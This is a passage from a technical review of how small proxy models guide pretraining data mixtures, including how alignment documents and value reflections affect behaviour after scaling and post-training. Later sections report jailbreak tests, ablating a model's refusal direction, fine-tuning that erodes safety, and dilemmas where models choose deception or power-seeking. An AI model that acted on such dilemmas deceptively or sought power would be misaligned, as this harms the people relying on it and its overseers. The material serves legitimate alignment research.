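| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

In the shortest run, training on WikiText alone means only two passes over it, so repetition doesn't penalize that mixture. At the target budget, the same mixture would mean 32 passes. A developer who used the best share from the shortest run would be off by 85 percentage points at the target budget, compared with 10 for the share from the sweep with the smaller corpus.

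The improvement held for every model except the smallest. These are the errors, in percentage points, when the developer sweeps only the smallest budget, about a sixteenth of the target:

| Parameters | WikiText, whole corpus | WikiText, matched | PubMed, whole corpus | PubMed, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 30 | 50 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
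| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 65 | 10 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

The 30-million-parameter model needed about 24 passes over WikiText in the target run. A sixteenth of the corpus has about 7 million tokens, which Zhou and colleagues think is too little text for such a small model to learn from.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of matching, because copying the answer of one short run is a crude way to use the whole corpus. When Zhou and colleagues swept two budgets with the whole corpus and extrapolated the trend, the error for the largest model on WikiText fell from 85 points to 9. For each mixture, the two runs together use 19% of the target's tokens and a single matched run uses 6%, so matching still saves about two thirds of the search tokens. With three budgets, the extrapolation was off by 5 points and the matched sweeps by 22. With four, the errors were 1 point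 and 11 points, but four budgets use 94% of the target's tokens, so there is little reason to run a proxy.

When WikiText and PubMed were in the same mixture, one matched sweep wasn't enough to find the best shares. For the 757-million-parameter model, it gave a mixture with 7.5% of each and an average loss of 2.852. The best mixture tested had 17.5% of each and a loss of 2.770, and extrapolating from two matched sweeps gave that same mixture. For the 124-million-parameter model, it took four matched sweeps to come within about 0.001 of the lowest loss. At both sizes, a single matched sweep did worse than two simple recipes based on the earlier results with one scarce source. The researchers did not test unmatched sweeps on the three-source mixture.

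An error of 10 points is much smaller than one of 85, but it means that the method recommended 5% when the best share was 15%. At an alignment share of 1%, being wrong by the same factor of three could matter a great deal. At the smallest budget, matching recommended too little of the scarce source for every model. A 3-billion-token proxy for a trillion-token run would have to cut the corpus by a factor of 333 rather than 16, to 1.2 million tokens, and the bias would probably be larger. Cutting by a factor of only 16 would keep 25 million tokens, but each proxy run would be 62.5 billion tokens long.

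### Passes in larger models

Zhou and colleagues used the same model size for the short runs and the target. Usually the proxy model is also smaller than the target, and the best number of passes over the small corpus can then differ between the two, even if the developer uses the same number in both runs.

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) gave each of several 100-million-token corpora an 80% share of the training data and trained models of different sizes. On a mathematical corpus, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 passes gave a lower loss at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.5 lower with 8 passes than with 16 in all 12 pairs of runs. On legal text, a 520-million-parameter model trained with the best number of passes for an 80-million-parameter model ended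 with a loss 2.5 higher than with its own best number.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* found the opposite trend, with the best number of passes rising slightly in larger models. Different token budgets probably explain the disagreement. Its experiments kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, so larger models also trained on more text. In Wang and Kanamori's runs, the number of passes alone determined the budget. Their 520-million-parameter model made its 8 passes in a run of 1 billion tokens, about two per parameter, and had little new text to offset the repetition.

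A proxy should therefore have about as many tokens per parameter as the target. The number of passes that works in the proxy may then be a cautious estimate for the target. If the budgets can't be kept in proportion, a sensible alternative is Wang and Kanamori's method, which uses loss curves from three small model sizes to pick three candidate numbers of passes, so a developer has to test only those in the large model. To check the method, they trained the larger models with all seven numbers of passes in their original plan. On medical and legal text, the three candidates included the best of the seven at both 200 and 520 million parameters.

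### Repetition and behaviour

All of these limits are based on loss or, in a few cases, benchmark scores. None of the experiments measured how often a model chooses a misaligned action, and the limits for behaviour could be quite different.

Results from Friedrich and colleagues' image generators suggest that repetition may weaken a small corpus less than the formula for effective data predicts. By that formula, 26 passes have only about half the effect of the same amount of new material. But at the same unsafe share, the models produced unsafe outputs at about the same rate whether they went through 96,000 different unsafe images about 3 times or 12,100 about 26 times. The harmless images were repeated just as often, so the comparison doesn't fully carry over to a small corpus surrounded by new text.

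There are arguments both for and against repeating alignment documents instead of adding new ones. If thousands of stories share one lesson, a model might learn it from a fraction of them, and repeating those could work as well as adding more. But a model that has nearly memorised its documents gains little from another pass, since there is hardly any error left to correct. It may also have learned the particular stories instead of the lesson they share, in which case it would choose well in situations like those in the corpus but no better than before in others.

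A developer can test this directly by keeping the share and the token count constant and changing only the number of different documents. In a 100-billion-token run with a 1% alignment share, every model trains on 1 billion alignment tokens:

| Different alignment tokens | Passes |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 |
| 400 million | 2.5 |
| 133 million | 7.5 |
| 40 million | 25 |

The smaller corpora should be random subsets of the largest, with a different subset for each seed. If the rate of misaligned choices is the same in every row, repetition within this range doesn't harm the behaviour. If the rate rises with the number of passes, but only on questions that the documents don't cover, like Tice and colleagues' textbook questions, the model has probably memorised more than it has generalised.

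### New documents instead of more passes

Developers can often avoid heavy repetition by enlarging the corpus. Tice and colleagues did so with about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so their runs used each one only about once.

Using web pages graded by quality, Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1%, which held 26 million tokens, with using a much larger collection from the 90th to the 99th percentile. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the larger collection. When the researchers cut all the collections to the same size, the top 1% gave the lowest loss, so repetition was the reason it did worse in the first comparison. The equivalent for alignment would be to accept somewhat less polished documents rather than make dozens of passes over the best ones. This wouldn't justify adding documents on a different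 subject, because relevance matters too. Stories about virtuous AI characters, for example, worked poorly for Tice and colleagues.

Sedova and colleagues mention paraphrasing documents as an alternative to repeating them but did not test it. The formula for effective data puts bounds on the benefit. Suppose a developer paraphrases every document once, which doubles the corpus to 800 million tokens, and keeps the share at 1% of a trillion-token run. If a paraphrase is as good as a new document, the run makes 12.5 passes and the corpus is worth 7.3 billion new tokens. If a paraphrase is no better than a repeat, the corpus is worth 5.3 billion, the same as without paraphrasing. The gain is therefore between zero and about 38%, depending on how much the paraphrases add.

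Rewording documents also doesn't make up for a share that is too low, as Gu and colleagues showed with constantly reworded biographies. Language models asked for thousands of documents on one theme may produce many that differ in little but names and settings. Counting these as separate documents overstates n and understates the number of passes, so a developer should remove near-duplicates before calculating how often the corpus will repeat.

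## Whether the best mixture changes with model size

Even when a proxy run repeats a small corpus as often as the target run does, the best mixture can change because the target is a larger model. A developer who applies small-model results to a large model may be relying on any of these claims:

- The predicted loss is right, so the target's loss on a mixture is close to the value from the fitted law.
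- The order is the same, so the mixtures keep their ranking from best to worst (rank preservation).
- The best mixture is the same, so the shares that suit the proxy best also suit the target best.

A law whose predictions are all 0.05 too low gets the loss wrong but still identifies the right order and the right winner. It is less obvious that the tested mixtures can keep their order while the best mixture changes. These losses are invented:

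| Code share | Loss, small model | Loss, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.010 | 2.000 |
| 45% | 3.023 | 2.053 |
| 60% | 3.090 | 2.144 |
| 80% | 3.250 | 2.336 |

Both models rank the four mixtures the same way, so the rank correlation is 1. But a quadratic curve fitted to the small model's losses has its minimum at 30% code, while the large model's curve has its minimum at 22%. Training the large model on 30% code would give a loss of 2.006, slightly worse than the 20% mixture already tested. A rank correlation compares only the tested mixtures, so it can miss a shift in the optimum between them.

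Nearly all the evidence on transfer concerns loss and benchmark scores, and effects on behaviour may transfer differently.

### Evidence that the order carries over

The most optimistic result is from RegMix, which reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between models of 1 million and 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Olmix*, where they trained proxies of 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters and targets of 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures of 24 web topics, and scored them by their loss on the correct answers to 52 tests. The rank correlation with the targets was above 0.89 for proxies of at least 15 million parameters but only 0.73 for the 1-million-parameter proxies.

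Several differences could explain the gap. Web topics resemble each other more than the Pile's sources do, which makes the mixtures harder to rank, and the Olmix score includes mathematics and code. The smallest Olmix proxies trained on only about 100 million tokens, a tenth of what RegMix used. On the Pile, a larger proxy seems to make little difference. When Zhao and colleagues increased their proxies from 1 million to 120 million parameters, the target model's average score changed by at most 0.05 points.

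*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 pretraining corpora using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It tested two ways to choose a corpus, ranking them all at a single small size or training several sizes and extrapolating a scaling curve for each corpus. None of the eight extrapolation methods picked the better corpus more reliably than ranking did for the same compute. Extrapolation can correct for changes in the ranking as models grow, but it also adds its own errors. The corpora were ready-made, though, and may differ more than two mixtures with slightly different shares.

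### Mixture search by model merging

Model merging offers a way to use larger proxies without training one for every mixture. The developer trains one copy of a base model on each domain, then averages the copies' parameters. If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters and θᵢ for those of the copy trained on domain i, the merged model for a mixture with shares hᵢ is

θ = θ₀ + Σ hᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀).

Merging the copies takes almost no compute, so the developer can test many mixtures directly on benchmarks. Merging works because a short training run moves the parameters roughly along the gradient of its loss, and the gradient of a mixture is the weighted average of the domains' gradients. It leaves out some interactions between domains, and these interactions grow as the copies move away from the base model.

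Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, applied this to midtraining with four domains: mathematics, code, example conversations and web text. They trained the copies on about 5 billion tokens each, scored 40 merged models, fitted a regression to the scores and used it to predict the best mixture. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture for 200 billion tokens averaged 58.4 on their benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a mixture their data team had tuned by hand. To check the ranking, they trained full models on 12 mixtures, and the rank correlation with the merged models was 0.92.

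The researchers then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the mixture found with the 8-billion-parameter model, and it again beat the hand-tuned mixture. This is useful evidence, but the two models differ less in size than their total parameter counts suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both use 1.4 billion. The researchers also transferred only one mixture and didn't search for the best one at 16 billion parameters. The test therefore shows that the mixture still worked well in the larger model, but not that it was still the best one.

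Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, developed a similar method called DeMix. They argue that very small proxy experiments often fail on hard tasks such as mathematics and code. To test this, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, then measured how well cheaper proxies reproduced the ranking. Their proxies were small in tokens, not in parameters:

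| Proxy | Total search tokens | General tests | Code | Mathematics | Average among the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2 billion tokens | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Trained on 8 billion tokens | 896 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Trained on 12 billion tokens | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Merged, 30 billion tokens per copy | 211 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

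The first three columns of correlations, which cover all 96 mixtures, don't really support the claim about hard tasks. Even the shortest proxies ranked mixtures well on mathematics and did worst on general tests. The problem does appear among the best 24 mixtures, where the 2-billion-token proxies had a correlation of −0.20 on mathematics. With 24 mixtures, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so these proxies were probably no better than chance at choosing between strong candidates for mathematics.

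Li and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on 12 of the mixtures in their comparison. The correlation between the two model sizes, calculated from the mixtures' average ranks, is 0.84, so much of the order held. But as in the invented example, the top mixture changed. The mixture that came first at 1.7 billion parameters came second at 8 billion, behind one that had tied for third. The difference at the top was small and could be noise.

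Merging is probably a poor tool for an alignment corpus. At a 1% share, the merged model moves only a hundredth of the way towards the copy trained on alignment documents. Li and colleagues also warn that the best shares found for very small categories may not be meaningful, because the effect of changing them is hard to estimate.

### AutoScale and the token budget

*AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found the best mixture for a 774-million-parameter model at 300 million training tokens and again at 1.2 billion. Each mixture beat the other at the token count it was chosen for, so their ranking reversed. "Scale" in the paper means the number of training tokens, and the model size stayed fixed.

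Their explanation is that domains run out of useful information at different speeds. Let Nᵢ be the number of tokens from domain i, and suppose that the domain contributes βᵢ / Nᵢ^γᵢ to the loss. At the best mixture, one more token must lower the loss equally in every domain, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving tokens between them:

βᵢγᵢ / Nᵢ^(γᵢ+1) = the same value for all i.

As the budget grows, this value falls, and each Nᵢ rises at a rate that depends on its γᵢ. Additional data from domains with a small γ stays useful for longer, so their share increases. If the developer knows the best token counts at two budgets, they can calculate the counts for a larger budget by multiplying each count at the second budget by the factor by which it grew from the first, raised to a common power chosen so that the counts add up to the new budget.

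Suppose the best mixture at 1 billion tokens is half web text and half encyclopedias, and that web tokens grow by a factor of 4 while encyclopedia tokens grow by a factor of 3:

| Total tokens | Web text | Encyclopedias | Web share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 50% |
| 3.5 billion | 2 billion | 1.5 billion | 57% |
| 12.5 billion | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 64% |
| 45.5 billion | 32 billion | 13.5 billion | 70% |
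| 168.5 billion | 128 billion | 40.5 billion | 76% |

The developer searches for the best mixture in the first two rows and calculates the rest. For m domains, each search takes 2m + 1 runs, with one baseline and two runs per domain, one with more of that domain and one with less. But if the search overestimates the encyclopedia tokens in the second row by 10%, the estimate in the last row is 46% too high, because the error compounds four times.

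Kang and colleagues tested the method on RedPajama with budgets of up to 10 billion tokens. With the resulting mixture, the 774-million-parameter model reached a given perplexity 28% faster than with the other mixtures they compared. Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, while varied web text kept lowering the loss in longer ones.

The basic projection rule could extrapolate a share that is far off if the alignment corpus is small. The formula that Kang and colleagues fit to their runs adds a constant to Nᵢ for what the model learns about a domain from other text. The basic rule leaves this constant out, and other text may contribute more than a small corpus does.

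### The capacity-aware law

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* deals with the size of the model itself. Its law, CAMEL, builds on Gu and colleagues' idea that domains compete for a model's limited capacity. If the model uses an amount mᵢ of its capacity for domain i, the loss on that domain is Cᵢ + Aᵢ/mᵢ^aᵢ. Training is assumed to divide the total capacity M in the way that minimises the overall loss. Solving this problem approximately gives

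L(h, M) = C + Σ Kᵢ / (uᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ).

Here uᵢ is a weighted sum of the shares, because the law describes the data with a few hidden domains, as Ye and colleagues did. The other letters are constants to fit. For any single loss, the best mixture can depend on M only if the βs differ. If they were all equal, a larger M would shrink every term by the same factor and leave the best mixture unchanged. The derivation assumes that these exponents are nearly equal, so evidence for a substantial shift has to come from experiments.

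The researchers trained models of several sizes on a fixed mix of mathematics and knowledge data (textbooks, academic texts and reference works). Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from the small one to the medium one, and the loss on knowledge data 4.3 times as much. The medium model had therefore made about 42% of the total gain on mathematics but only about 23% on knowledge data.

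The law was fitted on mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 590 million parameters (12 million active per token) to 7 billion (150 million active). Models of each size were trained on 11 mixtures: a reference recipe and ten variants, each with 20% more or 20% less of one of five domains. Only the last 20 billion tokens of training used these mixtures, so the results apply to midtraining. As models grew, the fitted optimum moved towards knowledge data and away from mathematics and code.

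They then trained a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active, on the mixtures that different methods recommended. The scores are weighted averages over seven benchmarks, with the weights set for four different goals:

| Source of the mixture | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for small models, used unchanged | 51.4 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
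| Exponential law (Ye and colleagues) | 51.9 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 52.6 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| CAMEL | 53.2 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

Adjusting for model size helped by 1.4 to 4.9 points. But even the unadjusted small-model mixture beat the best recipe from a manual search on the large model, which scored 49.6 on the balanced goal. CAMEL's lead over the law of Shukor and colleagues is much less certain. On the balanced goal, most of it comes from a 3-point advantage on HumanEval, or about five of that coding test's 164 problems. CAMEL also had a better choice of training runs, so its formula doesn't account for the whole lead.

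AutoScale found that reference works lose value in longer training runs, while CAMEL found that they gain value in larger models. These findings can both be true, because a model of fixed size gets less from each additional encyclopedia article, but a larger model has room for more of the facts in it. Model size and token budget usually grow together, so the two effects oppose each other, and neither experiment shows which is stronger.

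A developer who copied this design for an alignment corpus would learn little about what share to choose. If the reference share were 1%, varying it by 20% would give runs at 0.8% and 1.2%, with no control run at zero.

### Learning rates in proxy runs

Proxy runs can also rank mixtures in the wrong order because of their training settings. Developers usually train all proxies with the same settings to make the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is the wrong comparison, since developers tune the settings of a large run to its data. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus gave better loss and benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, but the deduplicated version did better on both at a slightly higher one.

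A single training step shows why this can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by roughly −aη + bη²/2, where a measures how closely the training gradient matches the direction that lowers validation loss, and b depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and b = 10, and corpus B has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B is now the better corpus.

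They address this by training the proxies with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a model of this size. The squared term then hardly matters. They prove that, with high probability, this preserves the order of two datasets for wide random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models.

They tested it on 23 data recipes, of which ten were mixtures of the Pile's domains and the rest differed in source, filtering or deduplication. The large models had up to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned their settings separately for each recipe. For each of three kinds of small proxy model, the rank correlation with a larger model was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at learning rates below 10⁻⁴. Choosing a recipe using proxies trained at ordinary learning rates could raise validation loss by more than 0.25, which is a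 large increase.

Training proxies at a very low learning rate is easy to try when the sweep measures loss, but it suits an alignment sweep less well. At that rate, a proxy's loss mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. The proxy also learns much less overall, and may not learn enough for its choices to change. All the runs used each document only once, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated data as an open problem.

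### Transferring an order of training instead of a mixture

In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) use a small model to find the order in which a large model should train on different skills. Each skill has a floor, a minimum improvement in loss that the model must reach, and they aim to reach all the floors with as few tokens as possible. After each round of training, their controller, LogFloor, gives a larger share of the next round to the skills furthest below their floors. They record these shares for a small model and use them as the schedule for a large one.

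In one experiment, a 70-million-parameter model produced a schedule for five academic subjects, and the researchers used it on eight runs of a 12-billion-parameter model. They also changed the schedule to find out which part of it mattered:

| Schedule for the large model | Rounds saved compared with equal shares |
|---|---|
| Full schedule in the original order | 60.3% |
| Only the most urgent skill in each round, in order | 25.0% |
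| The schedule's average shares, held constant | 10.3% |
| Full schedule in reverse | 6.0% |

Most of the saving came from the order of the data, and a fixed mixture kept little of it. In a related test, a better mixture for the proxy was again not reliably better for the target. As the search for a fixed mixture went on, the small model kept improving, but the large model's results went up and down.

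The 60.3% comes from one of three small-model schedules, which the researchers chose before any of the large runs. The other two also reached every floor. These were brief runs on models that had already finished pretraining. In a companion experiment with toy reasoning tasks, eight runs with equal shares used only about 825,000 tokens in total. It is unknown whether the order of skills would transfer over trillions of tokens of pretraining. The method also needs a floor for each skill, and a floor on alignment documents would again be a floor on loss.

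### Checks before extrapolating

A developer can run checks that take fairly little compute to find out whether a mixture chosen with a small proxy model is likely to work for a larger one. Each check has a possible result that should stop the developer from extrapolating.

1. **Change the learning rate.** Train the leading mixtures at the smallest size with two or three learning rates and several seeds. If the leader changes by more than the noise between seeds, stop using that proxy to choose between them.
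2. **Use at least two proxy sizes, preferably three.** Keep tokens per parameter and passes over small corpora the same. Compare the order among the best quarter of mixtures as well as overall. If the small proxy's leader is clearly worse than a rival at the next size, don't transfer the small proxy's mixture unchanged.
3. **Look for a trend in the optimum.** Fit a curve at each size, find the best share and plot it against the logarithm of model size. If the best share jumps back and forth, or if the error range at the target size covers most of the plausible shares, don't extrapolate it.
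4. **Hold out a larger run.** Fit the law without the largest proxies, predict their results and then compare. Sedova and colleagues and the CAMEL researchers both tested their laws this way. Include the predicted winner, the small proxy's winner and the current default. If the predicted winner loses to either of the others by more than two standard errors, reject the law.

The trend is often less certain than it looks. Suppose the best code share is 30% at 50 million parameters, 26% at 200 million and 22% at 800 million. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of model size predicts 14% at 12.8 billion. If each of the three estimates has a standard error of 3 points, the prediction has a standard error of 6.6 points, so the plausible range runs from about 1% to 27%, which is too wide for the developer to use the 14%.

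The held-out model should also be much larger than the fitted ones, so that it tests whether the fit extrapolates. If the largest fitted proxy has 200 million parameters and the target has 20 billion, a run at 2 billion tests a tenfold increase and leaves another tenfold increase to the target. A run at 400 million tests only a doubling, so its success would be little evidence about the remaining fiftyfold increase.

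When a check fails, the safest choice is usually the mixture that did best at the largest size the developer has tested. If several mixtures are tied within the noise at that size, training more small proxies won't show which is best, and the remaining compute is better used to test those mixtures at a larger size.

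## Whether effects on behaviour survive scale and post-training

Rank preservation is fairly easy to check for loss, because loss can be measured on any text, even for a tiny model. A disposition is harder to measure in a proxy model, which may be too weak to follow the test questions. The disposition may also change in post-training.

### Whether a small model can show a disposition

If a proxy model makes as many misaligned choices with alignment data as without it, it may be unable to follow the scenarios, so that its answers depend on wording and the order of the answer options. It may instead follow the scenarios but have learned nothing useful from the alignment documents, or it may have learned something that affects its answers only after post-training. The rate of misaligned choices can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs other measurements.

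*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and had trouble even getting meaningful answers from them. On multiple-choice questions, the post-trained models picked the option listed first about 95% of the time. The paper therefore presented each question with its options in every rotated order and summed each option's log-probabilities.

In an invented example with two options, suppose that coming first raises an option's log-probability by 3 relative to the other, and that the model also favours the honest option by 0.4. The honest option then leads by 3.4 when it comes first and trails by 2.6 when it comes second. Counting answers gives a tie, but adding the two margins gives the honest option a lead of 0.8. Adding the margins can detect a weak preference, but it doesn't show that the model would act on it, since the model would still pick the first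 option if asked only once.

A developer can also test a proxy model's understanding directly by asking it what a well-behaved AI would do in each scenario and what a misaligned AI would do. When Tice and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to play each part, it gave almost completely different answers in the two roles. If a proxy gives the same answers to both questions, its rate of misaligned choices does not measure its disposition.

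### Value reflections in pretraining

The *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* experiment started with 500 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 training corpus. A classifier flagged harmful documents, and a language model wrote a short first-person reflection on each of them and on an equal amount of harmless text. Each reflection assesses the text before it against a constitution of 35 value statements on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. A special marker precedes each reflection and also opens the assistant's turns in post-training.

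About 10% of the documents contained a reflection, but the reflections averaged only 53 tokens, so they made up 0.55% of the training tokens, or 2.7 billion. A developer who compared the 10% with another experiment's token share would overstate the share of reflections by a factor of almost 20.

The researchers trained three versions with reflections. The early version had them throughout pretraining, the late version only in midtraining, and the third in both stages. They also trained two baselines, one on the ordinary corpus and one with the harmful documents excluded from the loss. All five models then had the same post-training.

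The models took three kinds of test:

- 678 questions about applying the constitution, each with four options. The researchers classed 217 of them as hard.
- Moral dilemmas for an AI system with two options, of which at least one involves risky behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. None of the training data targeted these dilemmas. An audit found that only 42.8% of the original risk labels were clearly correct, so the researchers used only correctly labelled dilemmas.
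- Eight sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse.

### An early advantage that grew with scale

The researchers ran the whole comparison with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, then again with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The table shows how many percentage points better the early version did:

| Test | Early over late, smaller run | Early over late, larger run | Early over ordinary baseline, smaller run | Early over ordinary baseline, larger run |
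|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen dilemmas | about 4 | about 19 | 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | about 7 | about 14 | about 6 | about 18 |
| All constitution questions | 9 | about the same | 11 | 11.5 |

At both scales, the late version resisted jailbreaks as well as the early version or slightly better. On the dilemmas, the early version's lead over the late one was nearly five times as large in the larger run.

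A developer who had only the smaller run might well have chosen late insertion. All five of the smaller models picked the risky option in 63 to 67% of the dilemmas, a spread that could be noise. The jailbreak results did not favour starting early either, and late insertion is more convenient because it works with an existing pretraining checkpoint. At the larger scale, late insertion would have scored 19 points worse on the dilemmas.

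Early insertion did score higher on the constitution questions in the smaller run, with 37% correct against 28% for late insertion. But random guessing would give 25%, so late insertion and the ordinary baseline, at 26%, were barely above chance. The smaller run also gave no sign that the benefit would extend to unfamiliar dilemmas.

The larger run had 1.8 times as many parameters and five times as many tokens, so tokens per parameter rose from 59 to 167. The experiment therefore can't show whether the early advantage grew because of model size, longer training or both. The architecture also differed, and the reflections came from separate rounds of generation. Separating size from training length would require a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Based on the reported 790 GPU-hours for the smaller run and 6,300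 for the larger, these two runs would take roughly 5,200 GPU-hours for each version, less than one more run at the larger scale.

Each version had only one training run per scale, and the published error ranges don't include variation between seeds. With τ again as the spread between seeds, the 19-point advantage would be less than two standard errors only if τ were above 6.7 points, which seems unlikely. The growth from 4 to 19 points is less certain because it involves four runs instead of two. It would be less than two standard errors if τ were above 3.75 points, which is more plausible. Even if the growth is real, two scales aren't enough to distinguish steady growth from a sudden jump, so we can't use them to predict the advantage in a much larger model.

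Early and late insertion also differed in what the loss covered. The early version computed loss on both the annotated documents and the reflections, while the late version computed it only on the reflections and used the documents as context. In a separate test at the smaller scale, an early version without loss on the harmful documents did about as well as the ordinary baseline on the constitution questions, so some of the early advantage may come from learning the reflection and its document together. The test doesn't exactly match late insertion, because the late model had already trained on the same documents earlier in its run.

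### Post-training that matches the pretraining data

Before post-training, the early version and the ordinary baseline scored almost the same, even at the larger scale. On the constitution questions, the early version scored 52.1% and the baseline 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the dilemmas, the early version was 2.8 points better. After post-training, the gap on the dilemmas was 18.2 points, so a developer who tested only the base models would have missed most of the effect.

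The post-training data consisted of 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, based on the same constitution. For comparison, the researchers post-trained the models on the same prompts with the original answers from public datasets.

The early version had a large advantage on the dilemmas only with the matching answers. These answers also improved jailbreak resistance in every version. For example, attacks on the version with reflections in both stages succeeded 12% of the time with the matching answers and 39% with the original ones. Capability scores differed by at most 1.6 points. Using the same marker for the assistant in both stages had little effect.

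The researchers call this process persona binding. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to write as many characters, or personas, including the author of the reflections. Post-training then connects the assistant to that persona, but only if the assistant's answers resemble the reflections.

They tested this account on five articles of the constitution, one at a time, by removing every post-training example that cited the article. The early version still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary baseline never cited it. The early version must have learned those citations in pretraining, and it used them in its role as an assistant.

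It is less clear which part of the match matters. The reflections and the matching answers share the same values and author and have a similar style. The researchers didn't test answers that express the same values in another style, or answers in the same style with different values. A developer with an established post-training dataset would want to know which part matters before rewriting 300,000 answers.

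Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60% had little effect on results for the dilemmas or the constitution questions. The versions trained with reflections from the start did better at every share. More safety examples improved jailbreak resistance, but most of the gain came from raising the share from 0 to 5%.

The best alignment share in pretraining therefore depends on the later stages. If p(h, r) is the rate of misaligned choices with share h and post-training recipe r, a sweep with one recipe measures only that recipe's curve. With a different recipe, the curve could be almost flat, and the developer would have no reason to give the corpus more than a token share. To measure how much the recipe matters, a developer can compare two shares under two recipes A and B:

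interaction = [p(1%, A) − p(0, A)] − [p(1%, B) − p(0, B)].

If the result is near zero, the corpus has about the same effect with either recipe. The comparison takes little extra compute because both recipes can start from the same pretrained models. The matching conversations contain about 145 million tokens, or 0.03% of the number in the larger pretraining run.

Post-training can change other measures too. *The Magic Correlations* measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy across nine data mixtures. For models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between results before and after fine-tuning was 0.54 for commonsense questions, 0.31 for science and −0.40 for language inference. With nine mixtures, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.35, so only the commonsense correlation is much evidence of a relationship. Although these results concern confidence rather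 than values, they are another reason not to rank mixtures by their base models' results.

### Further training and the return to earlier behaviour

Developers often train a finished assistant further for a special purpose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the effect of this by training its models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Every version did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but the versions with reflections from the start stayed ahead. Jailbreak resistance largely disappeared. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought that share back to about 2% and also restored the results on values.

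The chemistry training also made the models worse at answering with a single letter. In the early version, the total probability of the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14. When the researchers had the model complete a sentence instead, its score on the constitution questions rose from 40% to about 56%. Without the sentence-completion test, the model's trouble with the letter format would have looked like a loss of values.

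In another test, the researchers edited the models' weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusals. All versions became vulnerable to jailbreaks, but the versions trained with reflections from the start still did better on values. This suggests that resisting jailbreaks and choosing well in a dilemma are partly separate, so a sweep that measures one can't replace a sweep that measures the other.

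Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why post-training effects are fragile. They treat a language model as a compression program with limited capacity and analyse what happens when a little new data disturbs a model trained on a large and a small dataset. In their analysis, the effect on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

|Dᵢ| · Δᵢ ≈ the same value for every dataset i.

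Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and Δᵢ is how much further the model's output distribution moves from that dataset. The relation is like that between two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 130 times as large as its post-training data, so if the rule held exactly, further training would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The result is only an order-of-magnitude claim and relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed.

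Their experiments support the general idea. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster when trained on the unsafe ones and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe answers. The initial decline was faster in a 7-billion-parameter model than in 4-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter models, and faster in a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in its earlier checkpoints. A small proxy model may therefore make the effects of post-training look more durable than they will be in the target model.

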